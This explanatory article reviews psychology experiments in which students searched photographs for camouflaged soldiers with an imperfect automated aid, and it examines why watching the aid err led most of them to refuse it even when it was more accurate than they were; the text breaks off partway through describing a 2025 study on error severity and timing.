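# How seeing an automated aid make mistakes changes trust in soldier-detection experiments

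## What are the soldier-detection experiments and how do they measure trust?

The soldier-detection experiments are psychology studies, begun in the late 1990s, in which people look for a camouflaged soldier in photographs with the help of a computer program that is sometimes wrong. Psychologists at Cameron University in Oklahoma and Appalachian State University in North Carolina ran them with a researcher from the US Army Research Laboratory. The studies belong to human factors, the study of how people and machines work together, and address an old problem in that field. People often follow an automated aid when they would do better alone, or ignore it when it would help them. The central finding was that most students who had watched the aid make mistakes declined to rely on it, even when it made half as many errors as they did.

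### The military background

The Army became interested in the question because of friendly fire. *Who Goes There* (1993), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment, an agency that advised the US Congress, put American battle deaths in the 1991 Gulf War at 148 and attributed 35 of them (24%) to American weapons. Friendly fire also caused 72 of the 467 non-fatal battle casualties. Military writers had usually assumed a rate of about 2%, but the agency thought this figure had always been too low, because medical records from the Second World War, Korea and Vietnam showed rates of 12% or more wherever good data existed.

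Of 58 friendly-fire incidents involving direct fire in those three earlier wars, the Army attributed 26% to misidentified targets and 45% to poor coordination. But misidentification looked like a problem engineers could fix. Of the 35 Americans killed by friendly fire in the Gulf, 28 were in vehicles, and it is much easier to mount an identification device on a vehicle than on a soldier on foot.

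The Army's main project was the Battlefield Combat Identification System, in which a gunner's set sends a millimetre-wave signal at a target and a friendly vehicle with the same equipment sends a reply. According to *Minimizing Friendly Fire* (1993), a General Accounting Office audit for Congress, a gunner who gets no reply may conclude only that the target is "unknown" and must fall back on the ordinary rules of engagement. A friendly vehicle without the equipment does not reply either. Many vehicles would have lacked it, because the Army planned to buy 1,520 sets and had sent more than 2,300 Abrams tanks and 2,200 Bradley fighting vehicles to the Gulf, besides tens of thousands of trucks.

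A device like this can work as designed and still do harm or no good. A gunner who treats silence as proof of an enemy will fire on friends who lack the equipment, and one who has seen the device fail may stop consulting it. Dzindolet (2001) started from this concern in *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems*, reasoning that identification devices should reduce friendly fire if gunners rely on them appropriately, but that earlier research on automation gave little reason to expect that they would. Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001) add some anecdotal evidence in *A Framework of Automation Use*, which mentions interviews in which Gulf War soldiers said they had turned off their automated systems. The Army Research Laboratory published that report, and one of its four authors, Linda Pierce, worked there.

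The engineering problem was still unsolved when the experiments were under way. GAO's *Combat Identification Systems* (June 2001) criticised the Defense Department for having no overall blueprint for its identification systems. The Army then expected its question-and-answer devices alone to cost more than $1 billion.

### What happens in one trial

In each session, a participant sits at a computer and views about 200 photographs of terrain at Fort Sill, an Army post in Oklahoma, each for about three quarters of a second. Roughly half of the photographs include one soldier, camouflaged to varying degrees, who can be easy or very hard to see. The rest show only terrain.

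The participant then says whether the soldier was "present" or "absent", with no time limit, and rates their confidence on a five-point scale from "highly confident" to "not at all confident". They can make two kinds of error, reporting a soldier who is not there or missing one who is. The instructions describe both as equally serious. This is a simplification, since a gunner would probably not see them that way, but it lets the researchers compare a person with the aid by counting errors, without having to decide how many false alarms are as bad as one missed soldier.

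Participants knew the aid as a "contrast detector". The researchers told them that it was a computer routine that rapidly scanned the photograph for contrasts that suggested a human being. If it detected that a soldier was probably there, the screen showed the word "present" with a red circle. Otherwise, it showed "absent" with a green circle. Participants who had to forecast the aid's performance were also told beforehand that it was not perfect. So participants knew roughly what the program looked for, but had no particular reason to expect it to fail on one photograph and succeed on another.

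The aid's accuracy varied between experiments. In *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems*, the researchers randomly assigned participants to an aid that was right about 90%, 75% or 60% of the time. The soldier appeared in about half of the slides, so the weakest aid was not much better than a coin toss, which would be right about 50% of the time.

### Aid first or aid second

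The task has two versions that differ in when the participant sees the aid's answer, and this timing matters a great deal.

| | Aid-first procedure | Aid-second procedure |
|---|---|---|
| The photograph | Appears for about 3/4 second | Appears for about 3/4 second |
| Next | The aid's answer appears | The participant answers "present" or "absent" |
| Then | The participant answers "present" or "absent" | The participant rates his or her confidence |
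| Last | The participant rates his or her confidence | The aid's answer appears |
| After all the slides | No further choice is necessary | The participant chooses whose answers will count for a reward |

The aid-first procedure is closer to how a gunner would use an identification device, because the aid's answer is available while the person is still deciding. Participants can also combine that answer with what they saw, following the aid when a slide was a blur and overruling it when the soldier was in plain view. The drawback is that reliance is hard to observe. If the aid and a participant both answer "present", she may have followed the aid or seen the soldier herself. The researchers have to infer reliance from how often participants err when the aid is wrong and when it is right.

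The aid-second procedure avoids this difficulty. Participants answer before they see the aid's answer, so the aid cannot influence their choice, and the experiment produces two independent sets of answers to the same 200 slides. A single decision then measures reliance. In the version that Dzindolet and colleagues describe, the researchers told students that they could earn $0.50 in coupons for the student-union cafeteria for every correct answer in ten randomly chosen trials, up to $5.00. Each student chose whether the payment would depend on his or her own answers or on the aid's, and then wrote down the reasons for the choice.

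Before they chose, some participants learned how many errors they and the aid had made. In other experiments, the researchers gave feedback after every slide, or both after every slide and at the end. These variations let the researchers distinguish people who refuse a better aid because they don't know it is better from people who refuse it despite knowing its error count and their own.

The reward choice is a useful measure because it records what people do, carries a small penalty for choosing wrongly, and doesn't require anyone to interpret a rating scale. But it is crude, because each participant makes only one yes-or-no decision after about 200 slides, and that decision is all or nothing. A student cannot keep her own answers where she felt sure and use the aid's for the rest, although a sensible user might want to. The confidence ratings contain some information about which slides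 she felt sure about, but the choice doesn't let her use it.

### Trust, reliance, misuse and disuse

In this research, *trust* is an attitude, how well a person thinks the aid will perform, and *reliance* is the behaviour of acting on the aid's answers instead of one's own. The reward choice measures reliance. Researchers have to ask participants about trust, either with a questionnaire or by having them predict how many errors the aid will make in the next 200 slides.

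A prediction of errors may not capture all of trust, depending on how trust is defined. Muir, one of the first researchers to study trust in automation, modelled it on trust between people. In her account, users come to trust a system because it is predictable and dependable, and because they have faith that it will behave as expected in situations they have not met before. In 1998, Cohen, Parasuraman and Freeman defined trust more narrowly, as the user's estimate of the probability that the system will be right in a given situation. A forecast of 20 errors in 200 slides is a measurement of trust under their definition, but under Muir's it would only be evidence about trust and would leave out part of what she meant by faith.

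On either definition, how much people trust an aid may not match how much they rely on it. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, say that people tend to rely on automation they trust, but that trust does not completely determine reliance. Suppose a student trusts the aid a good deal, predicting that it will make only 20 errors in 200 slides. If she believes that she will make only 10, she will keep her own answers, and this may be consistent with her beliefs even if she is wrong about her own ability. Dzindolet and colleagues base their account on this kind of comparison. They draw on earlier experiments by Lee and Moray, whose participants ran a simulated orange-juice pasteurisation plant and could operate each part of it by hand or leave it to automatic control. Participants tended to use the automation more when they rated its ability higher relative to their own.

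A student may also turn down the aid for reasons that have little to do with its accuracy, such as feeling that a reward should depend on her own work. So refusing the aid does not by itself show distrust, and someone who rates it highly on a trust questionnaire may still not use it when the decision matters. Because neither measure can replace the other, several of the studies collect both.

A 1997 article by Parasuraman and Riley named two errors people make with automated aids. *Disuse* is failing to rely on an aid when relying on it would give better results, and *misuse* is relying on one when ignoring it would be better. Dzindolet and colleagues open their report with an accident that fits the definition of misuse. In December 1995, the crew of an American Airlines Boeing 757 descending towards Cali, Colombia, typed part of a navigation beacon's code into the flight computer and took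 the first beacon listed. It was the wrong one, at Bogotá, well behind them, and the aircraft began to turn towards it and flew into a mountain. To illustrate disuse, Dzindolet and colleagues cite the many cases Parasuraman and Riley collected in which people ignored automated warnings, with disastrous results.

In the soldier-detection task both failures reduce to arithmetic. Take a participant who errs on 20% of the slides, or 40 out of 200.

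A participant who errs on 20% of the slides can expect 8 correct answers in the ten paid trials, which earn $4.00 in coupons. An aid that errs on 10%, or 20 out of 200, is superior because it makes fewer errors than she does. With its answers, she could expect 9 correct and $4.50, so basing her payment on her own answers instead is called disuse. An aid that errs on 30%, or 60 out of 200, is inferior. Basing her payment on it is called misuse, because she can expect only 7 correct and $3.50.

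Whether a participant should rely on the aid depends on the participant's own error rate as well as the aid's. A student who errs on only 5% of slides would be right to refuse an aid that errs on 10%. The researchers therefore need to know how well a participant does unaided before they can call the choice a mistake, and the aid-second procedure measures this directly.

The stakes are also small. In the example, either mistake costs the participant an average of 50 cents' worth of cafeteria food, so a student who prefers to be paid for her own work loses little by choosing that option. Dzindolet and colleagues acknowledge that the researchers did not vary the size of the payment in the early reward studies, so these studies cannot show whether people would choose differently if the payment were larger.

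### Participants and main studies

The participants were mostly college students, many of them from Cameron University, rather than gunners in combat. The students only had to say whether anyone was there, while a gunner with an identification device can usually see that something is there and needs to know whose side it is on. The contrast detector gives a definite answer, "present" or "absent", while the Army's device could confirm a friend but never an enemy. Dzindolet and colleagues thought it imperative that some of the later research take place in more combat-like conditions. The experiments are best read as general studies of how people treat an imperfect aid that happen to use a military task.

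The main studies, in order:

- **1999.** Dzindolet, Pierce, Beck and Dawe report experiments with the aid-second procedure and the reward choice. They also ask people to forecast the errors of an automated aid or of a human one, the human aid being the previous participant. Moes, Knox, Pierce and Beck report further experiments in which the aid's answer comes second.
- **2000.** Dzindolet, Beck and Pierce vary the feedback that participants get about their own performance and the aid's.
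- **2001.** *A Framework of Automation Use* brings these results together in a general account of why people use automation or leave it alone. In the same year *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems* appears in the journal *Military Psychology*. In that study 91 students view 226 slides, with or without an aid.
- **2002.** Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues (2002) publish three experiments with nearly 275 Cameron University students, and compare reliance on automated aids with reliance on other people.
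- **2003.** Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, report three more studies at Cameron, on how the aid's reliability, people's trust and their reliance are related, and on what changes when participants learn why the aid might err.
- **2009.** Beck, McKinney and colleagues (2009), in *Effects of Human—Machine Competition on Intent Errors in a Target Detection Task*, examine whether people become less willing to use automation when they have a personal investment in doing the task unaided.

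## What happens when people have watched the aid make mistakes?

### Expectations before the first slide

Students thought highly of the contrast detector before they had used it. The Cameron team measured this in experiments first reported in 1999 and published in *Human Factors* in 2002. The researchers told half of the students that they would see the contrast detector's answer to each of 200 slides before giving their own, and the other half that they would see the previous participant's answers. They also warned everyone that the aid, whether program or person, was not perfect. Each student then estimated how many errors the aid would make.

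Dzindolet and colleagues report that students predicted an average of 14.19 errors for the automated aid and 46.17 for the human aid. Tossing a coin would produce about 100 errors. The students therefore expected the program to be right about 93% of the time and a fellow student about 77% of the time. These predictions went against some earlier research, including a 1973 study by Halpin, Johnson and Thornberry, in which people tended to start with a low opinion of automation.

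Dzindolet and colleagues call their result a "bias toward automation", a name that is a little unfair to the students. The human aid was a stranger who would see each photograph for less than a second, and expecting a purpose-built program to do better than that person is not obviously irrational. The students might have answered differently about a trained observer.

Still, the average forecast of 14 errors was optimistic for the aids the team used. The three aids in the *Military Psychology* experiment would make about 20, 50 and 80 errors in 200 slides. A student who expected 14 would have seen more errors than that from any of them, even though the researchers had told her to expect some.

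The forecasts show how well students thought the aid would perform, but not whether they thought it would perform better than they would themselves. Dzindolet and colleagues call this important comparison the aid's *perceived utility*.

### The choice after 200 slides

The researchers used the aid-second procedure and its reward choice to study what students did after seeing the aid at work, and most students chose their own answers. Moes, Knox, Pierce and Beck told students in 1999 that the aid had made half as many errors as they had, and 67% still ignored it. In the studies that Dzindolet, Pierce, Beck and Dawe reported the same year, 81% relied on themselves, even among students who had learned that the aid was far superior. Beck and colleagues found in 2000 that 83% relied on themselves. Most students turned the aid down in all of the 1999 experiments, whether the reward was cafeteria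 coupons or extra course credit.

The students had just learned how many errors they and the aid had made on the same slides, so ignorance of the score cannot explain their choices. Where the payment depended on ten randomly chosen trials, the aid was the better bet because it had the better record.

We can't infer a trend from the three percentages. The experiments differed in their rewards and perhaps in how much better the aid was, since "half as many errors" and "far superior" may not describe the same gap. Dzindolet and colleagues also don't say how many students each percentage is based on. In a group of 50, the margin of error on 67% would be about 13 points either way, so the difference between 67% and 81% could easily be chance. The firmer result is that a majority of students refused the better aid each time.

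Researchers have seen similar behaviour in other detection tasks. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) note in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* that operators often rely too little on alarm systems, so the person and the alarm together distinguish real dangers from false ones less well than the alarm would alone. In *Leaving money on the table* (2025), 127 people did a detection task with and without a diagnostic aid. The researchers expected people to use the aid less efficiently as it became more reliable or as the task became harder. According to the paper's full title, operators used the aids less efficiently as the aids became more useful.

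But watching the aid make errors may not have caused the high rate of refusal. Every student in the reward experiments had watched the aid err, so there was no comparison group. Perhaps 81% would have kept their own answers anyway. This is a serious possibility, because Dzindolet and colleagues found in their 2002 experiments that people were generally biased towards relying on themselves, and because in one of the 1999 experiments only 23% of participants justified their refusal by saying that they trusted the aid less than themselves.

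In the 2002 experiments, some of the students worked with a human aid instead of a program. A general preference for one's own answers should count equally against both kinds of aid, yet students were more likely to disuse the automated one. They did so even though their self-reports favoured automated aids over human ones, and even though, before the task, they expected the program to make less than a third as many errors as a person.

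So working with the program put students off it more than working with a fellow student put them off that person. Dzindolet and colleagues suggest that people hold a "perfect automation" schema, a belief that machines hardly ever fail, which makes a machine's failures damage trust more. That explanation fits the data, but this comparison cannot establish it, because a program and a fellow student differ in other ways besides what people expect of them. For instance, a student may find it easier to turn down a program than a person.

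### What feedback changed

If students refuse a better aid because they misjudge how its performance compares with their own, accurate information should help. Dzindolet, Beck and Pierce tested this in 2000 by varying the feedback students got about the aid's superior performance. Some got it after every slide, some at the end of the 200 slides, and some at both points. The feedback reduced disuse of the aid.

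This is compatible with the 81% who refused the aid despite having feedback, since disuse can fall and still be the majority choice. The form of the feedback may also matter. In one passage Dzindolet and colleagues credit feedback after each slide "and/or" at the end, while in another they credit several forms of feedback together. If a single total at the end were enough, the 81% would be hard to explain. A total given after 200 slides probably has to change an impression the student has already formed, while feedback on every slide can shape that impression as it develops.

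Without feedback after each slide, a student in the aid-second procedure often cannot tell whether she or the aid was wrong. Suppose she answers "present" and the aid then answers "absent". Unless she saw the soldier clearly, she doesn't know which answer is correct. If she trusts her own answer, she will blame the aid.

An example shows how far this could distort her view. If she errs on 20% of the slides, the aid errs on 10%, and their errors are independent, 200 slides would divide up as follows.

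| | Number of slides | What she sees |
|---|---|---|
| Both are right | 144 | Agreement |
| Both are wrong | 4 | Agreement |
| Only the student is wrong | 36 | Disagreement |
| Only the aid is wrong | 16 | Disagreement |

The student and the aid disagree on 52 slides. If she always assumes she is right, she will think that she made no errors and that the aid made 52, when it really made 20. Real students are surely less extreme, because they know that some of their answers were guesses. But the example shows that people who "watch the aid make mistakes" may also be mistaking some of its correct answers for errors.

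Feedback after each slide corrects this. It shows her that she was wrong on 36 of the 52 disagreements. It also confirms that the aid was wrong on the other 16 and reveals the 4 errors they shared. Overall, the aid should still look much more accurate than she is.

Wiczorek and Meyer suggest that feedback might increase reliance on a system that is better than its user either by raising her trust in the system or by lowering her confidence in herself. In the soldier task it could do both, and a reward choice cannot distinguish the two effects. Dzindolet and colleagues emphasise self-confidence, because people in many other settings overrate their own contributions and abilities, and accurate feedback should reduce this.

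Similarly, people who have heard an alarm go off for no reason start to ignore it, which psychologists call the "cry wolf" effect. In 1995, Bliss and colleagues reduced this effect by telling people how trustworthy the alarm was. This suggests that similar information might encourage people to use a good aid, but it doesn't show that information can fully undo the effect of having seen the aid fail.

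### Hiding the aid's answers

A direct test would compare two groups of students who know equally well that the aid is better, when only one group has watched it make mistakes. Dzindolet and colleagues came close to this in 2003, in the second of three studies that examined trust and reliance together.

Much as in the earlier results, students in these studies generally started out considering the aid trustworthy and reliable. After they had watched it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers explained why the aid might err, which was the subject of the third study. *Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis*, a later review, adds that students with no experience of the aid thought well of it, which led them to rely on it when it was worse than they were (misuse). After students had worked with an aid, they tended to rely on it too little, even when it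 was better (disuse).

Students expected too much of the aid at first, so some loss of trust was reasonable. But those with a superior aid lost so much trust that they ended up trusting it too little. If the 200 slides had simply taught students how good their aid was, those with a superior aid would have come to rely on it and those with an inferior one would have stopped.

In Study 2, the researchers separately varied whether students could see the aid's answers on individual slides and whether they received continuous feedback showing that the aid was doing better than they were. Only students who received this feedback and could not see the aid's errors relied on the aid appropriately. According to the review, disuse was eliminated in this group.

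Students seem to have needed both continuous feedback and hidden answers to rely on the aid appropriately. Those who got the feedback but could also see the aid's answers did not rely on it as they should have, though they had been learning throughout the session that it was better than they were. Hiding the answers without giving continuous feedback was not enough either. A student in that condition has no errors to hold against the aid, but she also has little evidence about whether she should rely on it.

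The comparison between students who saw the aid's answers and those who did not is the best evidence in the series that witnessing errors matters, because it addresses a rival explanation that the reward experiments left open. Students might refuse the aid because they like to be in control, or because they think a reward should depend on their own work. Those motives should be just as strong when the aid's answers are hidden. Yet students who could not see the answers, and who knew that the aid was better, relied on it. A general preference for relying on oneself may still explain some of the refusals elsewhere, but it cannot explain why seeing the answers made a difference.

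The comparison also makes it less likely that students were reacting merely to knowing that the aid was imperfect. Feedback comparing the aid with the student makes little sense unless both make errors, so students with hidden answers had good reason to think the aid was fallible. They used it anyway, but they had not looked at a particular photograph and seen the aid get it wrong.

However, Study 2 does not isolate the effect of the aid's errors. Hiding the aid's answers hid its successes as well as its errors, along with every disagreement between the student and the aid, including those in which the student was wrong and blamed the aid. The study therefore shows that seeing the aid's answers, errors included, discouraged reliance, but it does not establish that the errors were the cause. That explanation is plausible, since it is hard to see why watching an aid succeed would put people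 off, but the repeated disagreement could have had its own effect. A better-controlled experiment would show all students the same number of the aid's answers and vary how many of those were wrong.

The reliance results are better supported than the claim that students "distrusted" the aid, because they do not depend on a questionnaire. Dzindolet and colleagues ended by calling for valid and reliable self-report measures of trust in automation, which implies that they did not think the field had them yet.

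Hiding the aid's answers is also not a solution for a gunner, who needs information from an identification device about the target in front of him. It worked in the laboratory because students could hand the whole task to the aid and let its answers determine their reward.

### Were a few errors enough?

The experiments do not show that just a few errors are enough to make users abandon a good aid, although people often summarise the research that way.

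The aid erred throughout the session. A student who made 40 errors and had an aid that made half as many would have encountered 20 aid errors, or about one in every ten slides. The aid did better than she did, but its errors were more than a few isolated failures. The researchers asked for only one reward choice, after the last slide, so they could not tell from it whether a student had given up on the aid after its third error or made up her mind when the question appeared on the screen.

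The reward experiments did not vary the number of errors that students saw while keeping everything else constant. The closest comparison comes from the *Military Psychology* experiment, in which the researchers varied the aid's accuracy. The weakest aid made about four times as many errors as the best one, yet participants did not rely more on the more accurate aids. They may not have known how many errors they were seeing. The experiment used the aid-first procedure, and Dzindolet and colleagues point out that students received information about the aid's reliability early on and not continually. The result therefore does not establish that the number of errors hardly matters.

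Studies that measure trust after every trial address this question more directly. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), people's trust rose when the automation succeeded and fell by more when it failed. The paper also discusses earlier experiments in which participants saw only one or two failures among 20 successes, and in those, too, a failure affected trust considerably more than a success did.

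Noticeable damage to trust need not lead to disuse, because trust can recover. Suppose, as a rough model, that each success adds a fixed amount to a person's trust and each failure subtracts a fixed amount. An aid that is right 90% of the time succeeds nine times for every failure, so trust in it will decline over a session only if one failure subtracts more than nine successes add. For an aid that is right 80% of the time, one failure must subtract more than four successes add. Failures can therefore weigh two or three times as much as successes, and trust in either aid will still grow.

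The threshold is much lower if people cannot tell who is right. The student in the example, who blames the aid for every disagreement, sees 148 apparent successes and 52 apparent failures. That is fewer than three successes per failure, so her trust will decline if a failure weighs three times as much as a success. The model is too simple to predict what anyone would do, because it assumes that each success raises trust by a fixed amount and each failure lowers it by a fixed amount. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* found that a success raised trust more when the person had failed at the task, and found weaker evidence that a failure lowered trust more when the person had succeeded. But the model does show why a student might lose trust in an aid that was right nine times out of ten.

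In other experiments, people carried on as before after a failure. In Lee and Moray's simulated pasteurisation plant, one of the three subsystems failed periodically. Muir had predicted that trust would drop quickly after a failure and recover slowly, and Lee and Moray wanted to see whether people would then switch to manual control. They rarely did. Once participants had assigned a subsystem to automatic or manual control, they usually left it that way for the rest of the session. The test was not quite fair, because the subsystem failed whether a person or the computer was controlling it, so a failure gave participants little reason to think they would do better themselves. In the soldier-detection task, a student who spots the soldier and sees the aid answer "absent" does have reason to think they would do better than the aid.

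People can also keep relying on automation that fails very often. In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had participants do two flight-simulation tasks by hand while monitoring an automated system that did a third. The system was right 87.5% of the time for some participants and only 56.25% for others. Both groups relied on it too much, but participants relied on it appropriately when its reliability alternated between the two levels. The participants were busy with the other tasks and may have missed many of the failures. People have to notice an error before it can make them less willing to rely on the aid, and in the soldier task the student only has to look at the slide, give her answer and compare it with the aid's.

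After a long session in which the aid erred repeatedly and they could compare its answers with their own, most students declined to rely on it, even though it was more accurate than they were. It is unclear how many errors this takes, or whether early errors reduce reliance more than late ones. An experiment could settle either question fairly easily by giving students the same aid, changing the number or position of its errors, and asking for the reward choice at several points instead of once.

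## Why can an obvious mistake outweigh a better overall record?

A student who keeps her own answers after learning that the aid made half as many errors must be weighing something besides the totals. Researchers have suggested four explanations. She may think too highly of her own performance. She may have seen the aid miss a soldier in plain view and concluded that it cannot be much good. A failure may lower her trust more than a success raises it. Or she may have expected a machine to be almost perfect, so that an error lowers her trust in it more than the same error would lower her trust in a person. All four could be true of the same student, but they lead to different predictions, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

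### An inflated view of one's own answers

Perceived utility is how good the aid seems compared with oneself, and a person can be wrong about the aid or about herself. A student who judges the aid's record correctly will still turn it down if she wrongly thinks her own is better. People overrate themselves partly because of *self-serving bias*, the tendency to credit successes to one's own ability and blame failures on circumstances. In the soldier task, students can easily blame their errors on how quickly each photograph disappears.

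Without feedback, even a student who isn't vain can underrate the aid, because she can check it only against her own answers. In the earlier illustration, she is right on 80% of the slides and the aid on 90%. They disagree on 26% of the slides, and the aid is right in 69% of those disagreements. But if she treats her own answers as the truth, she will score the aid at 74%, the share of slides on which it agrees with her.

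The same arithmetic works for any aid. If a person is right with probability *h* and the aid with probability *a*, they agree with probability *ha* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *a*). If the person is right 80% of the time, this is 0.2 + 0.6*a*.

| Aid's true accuracy | Accuracy as it appears to her |
|---|---|
| 100% | 80% |
| 90% | 74% |
| 75% | 65% |
| 60% | 56% |

Even a perfect aid would look only 80% accurate to this student, because she would count her own 40 errors in 200 slides as the aid's. Differences between aids would also look smaller to her. Aids that are right 90% and 60% of the time would appear to be 18 percentage points apart instead of 30. This may be one reason why participants in the *Military Psychology* experiment did not rely more on the more accurate aids, although the aid answered first in that experiment, so they were not comparing its answers with ones they had already given.

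Hardly anyone is this stubborn, and a real student would admit that she was wrong in some of the disagreements. But she will think the aid better than herself only if she admits to being wrong in more than half of their 52 disagreements in 200 slides. If she admits to 25, she will believe that she made 25 errors and the aid 27, when she actually made 40 and the aid 20. A modest amount of overconfidence can therefore reverse the ranking.

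Some evidence suggests that people underrate an adviser when they cannot check its answers. In three online experiments in 2020 and 2021, a team at the Technische Universität Berlin had people make ten decisions with an adviser's help, without telling them whether the adviser was right. It was right in all ten decisions for half of the participants and in nine for the rest. Yet participants put its reliability at 85% on average for assessing loan applications, 77% for reading simulated X-rays, and 75% for judging how reactive the contents of chemical containers were. The hidden-truth arithmetic predicts this kind of shortfall, but there are other possible explanations. People may be reluctant to call anything 100% reliable, and because the scale stops at 100, they can misjudge a perfect adviser only by rating it too low.

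Students' overconfidence in their own performance cannot fully explain the soldier-detection results. Most students still refused the aid after learning how many errors they and the aid had made, and they underused the automated aid more than the human one.

### Mistakes on easy slides

In the illustration, the student and the aid err independently. That assumption is probably wrong, because some slides are harder than others for everyone. Even if the aid's total number of errors stays the same, the number she could catch depends on which slides it gets wrong. Suppose that she still makes 40 errors and the aid 20. If all 20 of the aid's errors fall on slides that she also gets wrong, the two disagree on only 20 slides, and the aid is right on every one. If all 20 fall on slides that she gets right, they disagree on 60, and she could catch all 20 of the aid's mistakes.

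A participant can also be sure that the aid is wrong when it errs on an easy slide, even without feedback. On a difficult slide, she cannot tell whether the aid has found a soldier she missed or reported one who isn't there. A good aid could help her most on the difficult slides, so she gets very little evidence of its best successes, even though she has solid evidence of its worst failures.

When the program misses an easily visible soldier, she may also conclude that it surely can't find a well-hidden one. This would be a fair inference about another student, since people tend to find the same photographs difficult. It is much less reliable for a contrast detector, which might miss a soldier in plain view because his uniform was about as bright as the grass behind him, then find another from an edge too faint for a person to notice in under a second.

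Researchers published a direct test of this idea in 2006, in which participants looked for targets with an automated aid. In the first experiment, the aid missed targets only on easy trials for some participants and only on difficult trials for others. In the second, the aid erred either on difficult trials alone or on both difficult and easy ones, and the researchers also varied whether its errors were misses or false alarms. In both experiments, participants whose aid erred on easy trials trusted it less, and they disagreed with it more on the difficult trials. They performed worse as a result. Misses and false alarms had similar effects.

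This is good evidence for the obvious-error explanation, because the researchers chose where the errors fell and measured both trust and reliance. The effect on difficult trials is especially telling, because participants carried their distrust over to trials on which they needed help. Ignoring the aid on easy trials would have been sensible, since it had performed poorly there.

The reward choices alone don't show how much of the refusal in the soldier-detection experiments came from the aid's errors on easy slides. Researchers could use the confidence ratings to identify the slides each student felt sure about, count the aid's errors on those slides, and test whether that count predicts the student's choice better than the aid's total number of errors does.

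If obvious errors are what damage trust, people who know more about a task should react more strongly, because more of the errors will look obvious to them. In one experiment in *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* (Han and Ko, 2025), 294 people received investment advice over three rounds from an AI adviser that was sometimes inaccurate. Trust fell more sharply after an error among participants with greater financial literacy. People with more expertise also differ in other ways, such as having higher standards, so this result is only suggestive.

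People can keep most of their trust in an adviser after it makes an obvious mistake, as they did in the Berlin experiments. One of the adviser's ten recommendations, on the seventh trial, was blatantly wrong. In the loan task, it recommended a full loan for someone with no job and a lot of debt. In the X-ray task, it estimated that 8% of an image was suspicious when the true figure was 59%. Participants who had seen the error in the loan task gave the adviser an average trust rating of 77.7 out of 100, against 81.5 for those who had not, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Trust fell more clearly in the other two tasks. The researchers had excluded everyone who followed the bad advice exactly, including 19 people in the loan task, so most of the remaining participants had probably noticed that something was wrong.

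### Failures that weigh more than successes

Perhaps any failure, obvious or not, affects trust more than a success does. The best measurements come from *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, which followed 75 people from one trial to the next. Participants looked at 150 pictures for two seconds each, then spent four minutes writing about famous people so that they would forget some of what they had seen. In each of 40 trials, they saw two pictures and chose the one they remembered. An automated aid then recommended one of the two, and they could change their answer. Finally, they learned whether their answer was correct and rated their trust in the aid on a scale that the researchers converted to 0–100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time.

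The average change in trust depended on who had been right:

| Person's first choice | Aid's recommendation | Person's final choice | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

Trust fell most when participants gave up a correct answer because of the aid's bad advice, and it fell significantly less when they ignored that advice. So participants judged the aid partly by the outcome, even though the outcome also depended on their own decisions.

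The table only weakly supports the obvious-error explanation. When both final answers were wrong, the aid lost 5.0 points for a failure if the person had first chosen correctly and 4.2 if not, a difference that could be chance (*p* = .07). A correct first choice also does not mean the person found the trial easy, since a pure guess between two pictures is right half the time.

The researchers use self-serving bias to explain another near-tie. They had expected the aid to gain noticeably more when its good advice led to a correct final answer than when the person ignored it, but the gains of 1.9 and 1.6 were too close to tell apart. They think people who owed a correct answer to the aid may have withheld some of the credit. That is possible, but a perfectly fair judge would also rate the two cases the same, because the aid's advice was equally good in both.

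An example with invented numbers shows how trust can fall in the rough model of fixed gains and losses even when the aid is doing well. Trust runs from 0 to 1, each success adds 0.01, and each failure subtracts 0.08. If the aid is right 85% of the time, then over 100 slides its 85 successes add 0.85 and its 15 failures subtract 1.20, a net loss of 0.35. A student who starts at 0.90 will be at 0.55 after 100 slides and 0.20 after 200. If she is right on 80% of slides herself, she will have lost most of her trust in an aid that is more accurate than she is. The break-even accuracy is 8/9, or about 89%, so trust in an aid that is right 90% of the time would rise slowly.

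The measured adjustments are much less lopsided than that. In rough averages from the table, a success adds about 1.6 points and a failure subtracts about 4.3, so the break-even accuracy is near 73%. The trust ratings after the last trial fit this fairly well, averaging 57 for the aid that was right 70% of the time, 74 for the 80% aid, and 82 for the 90% aid. The aid's reliability had no detectable effect on the size of individual adjustments, and people trusted the worst aid least because it failed more often.

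Adjustments of this size would not lower people's trust in an aid that is right 90% of the time, provided they can tell when it is right. But the student who judges that aid to be right 74% of the time is almost exactly at the break-even point, so her trust would fall if she reacted slightly more harshly to failures.

Reacting more strongly to failures than to successes can also be rational. A student might expect the aid to be right 93% of the time, as the average student did beforehand, and treat its successes and failures simply as evidence about its accuracy. A success would then teach her less than a failure, because she expected it. Under the usual statistical rule for revising such an estimate, the ratio between the two adjustments equals the ratio of expected successes to expected failures. Here that ratio is 93 to 7, so one failure should lower her estimate about 13 times as much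 as one success raises it. She will still end up roughly right about the aid, because the ratio falls as her expectations fall and each new slide changes her estimate less than the one before. The invented student who loses 0.08 for every failure goes wrong because she reacts by the same amount however much she has already learned.

*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* measured trust but did not analyse reliance. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey found a similar asymmetry in both trust and behaviour. Their participants supervised a system with an aid that identified faults and helped to manage them. Groups differed in how long they worked with the aid before it failed and in whether this was its first or second failure. Failures had a stronger effect than correct recommendations on trust, complacency (leaving the aid unchecked) and automation bias (acting on its advice too readily).

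### Severe errors and late errors

Two aids with the same number of errors can also differ in how serious the errors are and when they happen. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) varied both in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*. They asked 364 people to play either a military operator looking for security risks or a social media moderator protecting children from harmful images. Each participant saw an AI system classify 14 images. The system made exactly one mistake, a false alarm that flagged something harmless as dangerous, except in a comparison group that saw no errors. The mistake came first, last or at a random point. A separate group of 117 people had already rated how severe the false alarms were.

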